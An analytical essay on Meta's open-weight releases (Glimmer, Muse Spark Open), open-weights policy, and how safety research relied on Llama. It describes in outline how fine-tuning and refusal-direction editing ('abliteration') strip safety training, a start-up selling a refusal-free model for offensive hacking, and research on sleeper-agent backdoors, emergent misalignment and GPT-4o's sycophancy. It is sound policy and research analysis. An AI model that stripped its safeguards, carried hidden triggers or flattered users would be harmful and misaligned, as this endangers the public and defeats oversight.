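Glimmer is weaker than Muse Spark, so Meta's safety framework did not require a full assessment. Meta assessed it anyway and rated it "moderate or lower" in all three areas of severe risk. It tested the model on chemistry and biology but inferred the ratings for cybersecurity and loss of control from those of the original Muse Spark. Glimmer scored below Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on all six chemistry and biology benchmarks on the card. Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats.

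The card describes no test after adversarial fine-tuning. Such a test would help show how much ability an attacker could get from Glimmer. The model's compressed version runs on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, so it could put that ability within reach of more people even if it is not the most capable model available. Meta could reasonably reply that an attacker who can fine-tune Glimmer could fine-tune a stronger open model instead, though Kimi K3, for example, needs far more hardware.

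### Muse Spark Open

Meta released the larger model, Muse Spark Open, on October 15, nine weeks after promising it. It has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at a time, CNA reports. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which many of the layers contain separate sub-networks and the model uses only a few of them for each token. Muse Spark Open uses 8 out of 256, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026).

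This reduces the computation for each token but not the memory needed, because the next token may use different sub-networks. At 16 bits per weight, the model would need about 1.6 terabytes, twice as much as the largest Llama 3.1. Meta and Apple got it running on two linked Mac Studios with up to a terabyte of memory in total, which is enough only if each weight is stored in fewer bits. Many university groups will be able to run the model in some form, but fine-tuning it is much harder, even with LoRA.

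The open version had more safety training than the one on Meta's servers. Meta's reason was that people can modify open-weight models and run them on their own, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance*. Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model* summarises a PyTorch blog post, which adds that the training should make the model harder to misuse when there are no guardrails around it. AFP's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) quotes a Meta statement that refers to "strong safeguards".

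These statements concern a model without its outside guardrails. Such a model can refuse reliably and still stop refusing after a few minutes of fine-tuning, as Llama 2-Chat did. None of the three articles describes the extra training in detail or mentions a test after adversarial fine-tuning. That is weak evidence that Meta did not run one, because news stories about a product launch rarely cover such things.

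According to Mint, Meta did say that the model met its release criteria. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026) says that the company's framework applies to both open and closed releases and that it evaluates models before and after applying safeguards. The model without safeguards is closer to what an attacker would have than the finished product is, but testing it measures what it can already do. If fine-tuning adds real skill in biology or hacking, only a test like OpenAI's, which measures what the model can learn to do, will detect it.

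Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how a model descended from Muse Spark met the criteria. The original was high risk without safeguards, and the open version cannot depend on the monitoring that helped reduce that risk. Meta may have relied heavily on the extra safety training, or it may have argued that other open models were already about as capable. The second argument would be stronger, since no safety training tested so far has held up well against a determined user who has the weights.

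The licence lets academics use the model without financial limits and lets developers train their own variants and distil smaller models from it, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. The main restriction is that businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement before they can sell access to the model.

Meta has not gone back to releasing its best models, though. Three days before it released Muse Spark Open, it announced two stronger models, Wonder and Wonder Full, and kept both closed. Under the current policy, outside researchers get a capable model after some delay, while the newest one stays on Meta's servers.

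### Official rules

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The companies acknowledged that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need the models too. For example, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation because the safeguards on closed ones misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack.

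A required fine-tuning test would be compatible with most of this. Developers could still release open weights in general, but they would first have to find out what a model can become. They might object that the test is unrealistic because most people with bad intentions cannot train a language model, though such people can use a model that somebody else has altered. In late August 2026, a start-up called Abliteration launched a commercial version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model only weeks old, after removing its refusals. It advertised this version for offensive hacking and security testing.

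That month the US government introduced a voluntary framework under which leading developers have new models checked for safety before release. Open-source models are the easiest to modify, but the framework leaves them out, according to *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), an article from the Taiwanese business outlet 商傳媒.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, but according to TechCentral.ie, the exemption ends if a model poses a systemic risk. The European Commission can then require an assessment before release and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Meta has refused to sign the accompanying code of conduct, but the Act still applies to the company. A duty to assess a model does not by itself settle whether the developer must fine-tune it for harm before testing it, and whether the developer does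 so can determine the assessment's result.

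## How much of this research depended on Llama

Many experiments on refusal, steering and planted flaws used Llama. How much credit Meta deserves for this research depends on whether researchers needed open weights at all, whether another open model would have served as well, and whether the leak of March 2023 made any difference. The table shows which models some of the main studies used, what access they required and where their authors worked.

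| Study | Models | Access required | Authors' affiliations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2-Chat, Vicuna | White-box | Center for AI Safety, several universities |
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2-Chat, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Fine-tuning, with the weights or through an API | Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM Research, Stanford |
| Arditi and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen, Yi, Gemma | White-box | Independent, ETH Zürich, University of Maryland, MIT, Anthropic |
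| Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 2 and Llama 3 with added defences | White-box | Princeton, Google |
| Betley and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o, several open models | Fine-tuning, with the weights or through an API | Truthful AI and others |
| Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | White-box, inside the company | OpenAI |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 2025 | Their own models | Training from scratch | EleutherAI, UK AI Security Institute, Oxford |

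### Open weights

Researchers could fine-tune models without open weights. Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals on OpenAI's servers, where the only training setting they could choose was the number of passes over the data. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites Zhan and colleagues, who also removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning API. So even if Meta had released nothing, researchers would very probably have learned by the end of 2023 that a little fine-tuning undoes safety training. Betley and colleagues also first reported emergent misalignment in a closed model, GPT-4o.

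Researchers limited to a fine-tuning API would have found it harder to learn why fine-tuning changes a model's behavior. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of open models during training, which let them see when misalignment appeared. Wei and colleagues froze chosen weights to see whether the models would still refuse requests after fine-tuning. Researchers could not run either experiment through an API that offers only one setting.

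Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic ran experiments that read and edited activations in GPT-4o and Claude, but outsiders had no real alternative to open weights for this work. If the leading companies had let outsiders run such experiments on their servers in 2023, much of the research on steering and refusal could have gone ahead without a public release of weights.

Open releases also created the need for research on durable safeguards, because a model needs protection against people who edit its weights only if those people can get the weights. TAR, RepNoise and the tests that defeated them all address this problem, so it would be odd to count all of this work as a benefit of open releases.

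### Llama in particular

Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in 13 chat models, eight of which came from the Qwen, Yi and Gemma families. Meta and Google had trained their models using people's preferences between answers, while the Qwen and Yi models had learned to refuse from fine-tuning on examples. The refusal direction appeared in both groups, so it did not depend on Meta's training method.

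Llama 2 was in some ways an awkward model for this research, and a team that had started with Qwen would have found a clearer result. With the default system prompt, the edited versions of Llama 2's two larger chat models gave harmful answers to only 6.9% and 4.4% of HarmBench's requests, compared with between 78.0% and 84.3% for the three edited Qwen models.

The case that this research depended on Llama rests mostly on timing. In Yang and colleagues' tests of October 2023, only the Llama 2-Chat models refused every harmful question before fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues had few other thoroughly safety-trained models to choose from in early 2024. Gemma, the other early family in the refusal study that was trained on preferences, came out in February 2024, seven months after Llama 2.

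Llama 2 therefore probably let research that needed a thoroughly safety-trained model happen about half a year earlier. This is a rough guess, because without Llama 2 a competitor might have released a similar model sooner, or might have felt less pressure to release anything.

### The leak

There is little evidence that safety research needed the leak. Academics could already apply to Meta for the first LLaMA models, which had no safety training to study. The experiments on refusal used Llama 2, which Meta released officially.

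The leak may still have helped indirectly. Many hobbyists got the weights and quickly worked out how to run and fine-tune them on cheap hardware, and researchers later benefited from some of the same tools. The leak might also have made Meta more willing to publish Llama 2 by showing how much outsiders would build on its models. But Stella Biderman had expected leaks to make companies less willing to share, which was just as plausible at the time, and nobody outside Meta has shown what role the leak played in the decision.

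### The move to Qwen

If Llama had been irreplaceable, researchers could not easily have switched to other models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) has the best data on which models they use. It searched 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models, then used a classifier to separate papers that used a model from papers that only mentioned one. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. The table gives the share that used each model family in the first half of 2026. Papers that use a single family are more likely to be applied research, while those that use several tend to compare models.

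| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (closed models) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | 1.9% | 14.6% |

Llama's share had peaked at 12.0% of papers using a single model family in 2025 and 58.7% of papers using several in 2024. Part of the change is geographical. After adjusting for other factors, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. Among the papers with no visible link, non-Chinese open-weight models, including Llama, were still twice as common as Chinese ones.

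Downloads and fine-tuned versions show a larger shift away from Llama. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Qwen passed Llama in total downloads from Hugging Face in September 2025 and had almost twice as many by March 2026. Llama's share of newly published fine-tunes and adapters fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026, while Qwen's reached 69%. Automated systems inflate download counts, especially for small models, so these figures are a poor measure of research.

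Any model family can also be expected to decline, as Llama did, once its developer stops publishing good successors. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked how often researchers adopted 62 models after their release. Use peaked after about four years for models released in 2019, and after about a year and a half for those released in 2023. Each later release year shortened a model's lifespan, defined as the time its use stays above half its peak, by about 23%. Release year predicted lifespan better than whether the weights were open.

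None of these counts covers safety research alone, where the move seems to have been slower. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, used models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-2 families and noted that Qwen 2.5 had not yet been studied extensively. Williams wrote in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (April 2026) that the Llama 3 models were still popular with researchers, unlike Llama 4. Sheshadri and colleagues built *AuditBench* mainly on Llama 3.3. But by November 2026, Domingues and colleagues had tested eight models for emergent misalignment, one of them a Llama model, and Young had studied abliteration without using any.

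OLMo attracts researchers because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and copies of the model from different stages of training, which Meta has not done for Llama. Moskvoretskii and colleagues needed such copies to find persona vectors early in pretraining.

By 2025 researchers could replace Llama and continue this kind of work, but that doesn't show they could have done so in 2023, when the alternatives were weaker. Relying on any one model family is also risky, because results may not reproduce on other models. The newsletter Interconnects AI warns of this for the many academic experiments that now use Qwen, and the same risk applied to early findings that came from Llama 2-Chat alone.

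### Who does safety research

Open weights might also have changed who works on AI safety and what they do. The refusal project, for example, began in one training programme, continued in another, and led to a paper whose first author listed no institution. Without a downloadable chat model, that team would have had to study something else.

MATS, the second of those programmes, reports that 429 people applied and 63 took part in the winter of 2023–24. Their mentors included Jeffrey Ladish, Neel Nanda, Alex Turner, Andy Zou and Stephen Casper, all of whom have worked on fine-tuning, steering or tampering with open models. MATS also reports that interpretability featured in 52% of the participants' presentations.

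By summer 2026, about 2,200 people were applying for about 120 places, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026). Applications had grown fivefold while places had only doubled.

It is hard to say how much of this growth came from open weights. After its 2023–24 programme, MATS decided that it had too much interpretability, and for winter 2025 it shifted places towards evaluations and towards oversight and control. Researchers can do much of that work through an API. Applications kept rising even though white-box research made up a smaller share of the programme. This may suggest that downloadable weights were not the main attraction, but applicants may not have known or cared about the change.

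Funding clearly affected the growth of this research. MATS lacked the money to admit as many people in 2023–24 as its mentors wanted. It had cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, and the savings paid for about 18 extra participants, more than a quarter of the group. Better models also contributed by making the risks seem nearer and giving researchers more interesting behaviour to study.

MATS still has a theory track, which includes agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning agents. But experimental projects are prominent, and the spotlight talks MATS (2026) selected from its winter programme included one on using fine-tuning to uncover misaligned models.

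No survey seems to have asked safety researchers what they would have done without open weights. The closest evidence is still Bucknall and Trager's interviews, in which some researchers said they had dropped lines of work because they lacked access to models. More money and better models probably explain most of the field's growth and much of the move towards experiments. Open weights had more effect on which experiments people outside the large companies could do.

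### Whether findings carry over to closed models

The value of this research depends partly on whether its findings also hold for the strongest closed systems. The best open systems are fairly close behind those. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at several months, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at about a year. However, many experiments use models much smaller and older than the best open ones.

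Fine-tuning also removed refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which lost more of its safety training than Llama 2-Chat did. Researchers found emergent misalignment first in GPT-4o and then in several open models. Probes have also worked on a closed company's models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites research on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a particular trigger appears. Ordinary tests missed the hidden behaviour, but researchers at Anthropic could detect it in the models' activations.

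Honesty vectors are a less encouraging case. The vector Zou and colleagues found in a Llama-based model did well on text like its training examples, but a simple honesty vector barely helped Wang and colleagues at Anthropic detect lies in Claude. The Anthropic team also used a harder test, so the comparison does not show that closed models are different.

Results also often don't carry over between open models. Llama 2-Chat responded to its system prompt in a way that Qwen did not, and Domingues and colleagues found a large shift towards misalignment in one open model and almost none in another. A finding that holds across several families of open models is therefore much better evidence about a closed model than a finding from Llama alone.

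The amount of safety training may matter more than whether the weights are public. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) compared 24 models and gave the closed ones an average alignment score of 4.05, against 3.41 for the open ones. The nine lowest scores all belonged to open models. But OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b came seventh overall, which suggests that a developer can close much of the gap. A weakness in an open model that had little safety training could be a result of that, so researchers should be careful about attributing it to language models in general.

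Size and architecture cause further problems. Barez and colleagues report that methods for tracing a behaviour to particular parts of a network can need more computing power than is practical for the largest models. Many newer models, including Muse Spark Open, also use a mixture of experts. If a researcher replaces one activation in such a model, later layers may select different sub-networks, which makes it hard to tell whether the activation itself or the new selection changed the output. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 models do not have this complication.

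Outsiders usually cannot check any of this, because they cannot read a closed model's activations. They rely on what companies choose to publish, and a company may have less reason to report that a method failed. Closed products also have filters and monitoring around the model, so the whole product may be less vulnerable than an experiment on the model alone suggests.

### Whether the research justified the releases

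In 2024, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term includes what people could already do with closed models, older open models and ordinary tools such as search engines. An analyst using this framework starts with a specific threat, such as phishing, and asks how serious it already is and how well existing defences work. The analyst then looks for evidence that the open model makes the threat worse and considers how easily defences could adapt.

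By this standard, the safety-trained version of Llama 2 added little risk, because people could also use the base models or fine-tune away GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The release as a whole is harder to assess because it included those base models.

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reported on whether the government should restrict open weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the agency found too little evidence to support restrictions at the time, but advised the government to prepare to track the risks and respond as models improved. It left open what the government should do about stronger models.

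Supporters of release can point to research that would otherwise have stayed inside a few companies or not happened at all. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that open weights let independent researchers verify what developers say about a model's abilities and safety, although nobody can reproduce the training without the data and code. In work on durable safeguards, for example, Qi, Wei and colleagues used published models to find that two defences were weaker than their developers had reported. Supporters can also argue that it was better to discover how fragile refusals are in 2023, when the models could do limited harm, than after companies had come to rely on them.

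Critics can answer that the most important warning, that fine-tuning removes refusals, did not require open weights. They can also argue that research on open models helped people misuse them. Within weeks, hobbyists turned the work on the refusal direction into a technique called abliteration, and thousands of uncensored models followed. It is also unclear how much the rest of the research has improved safety. Barez and colleagues, who are sympathetic to interpretability, write that researchers have largely not tested the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer.

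Another drawback of releasing weights is that it cannot be undone. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back to an earlier version in 2025 after an update made it excessively sycophantic. OpenAI could not have done this for copies of gpt-oss that people had already downloaded. Casper and colleagues also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This shows that open weights have already led to serious harm, although it is not evidence about Llama.

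The risk from removing safeguards also grows as models become more capable. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) estimates a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying the share of dangerous questions it answers by its score on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Suppose removing the safeguards raises the share answered from 5% to 95%. For a model that scores 60% on the harmless questions, effective capability rises from 0.03 to 0.57, a gap of 0.54. For a model that scores 80%, the gap is 0.72. The measured gap widened with model size in both Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, but these are only two families, and scores on the harmless questions may overstate the models' dangerous knowledge.

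A fair comparison should measure both the benefits and the risks against what would have happened without Llama 2. If other open models would soon have allowed the same experiments, Llama 2 deserves credit only for the research it brought forward, and blame only for misuse that would not have happened with those other models.

On this basis, the research probably justified releasing Llama 2. The gain was modest, perhaps half a year's head start on some experiments and wider participation in them, but the added risk also seems to have been small. The argument is weaker for much more capable models, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack benefits from almost any increase in ability, while safety researchers often do not need the newest model. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in models with as few as 1.8 billion weights, and Sheshadri and colleagues were still using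 a 2024 Llama model for their auditing tests in 2026.

Some questions do require a model close to the frontier. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1, a capable Chinese model, allowed independent safety research of this kind. They also recommend staged release, in which a developer gives partial access first and watches for problems before publishing the weights. If that early access let researchers read activations and fine-tune the model, they could do much of this work before the developer made the irreversible decision to publish.
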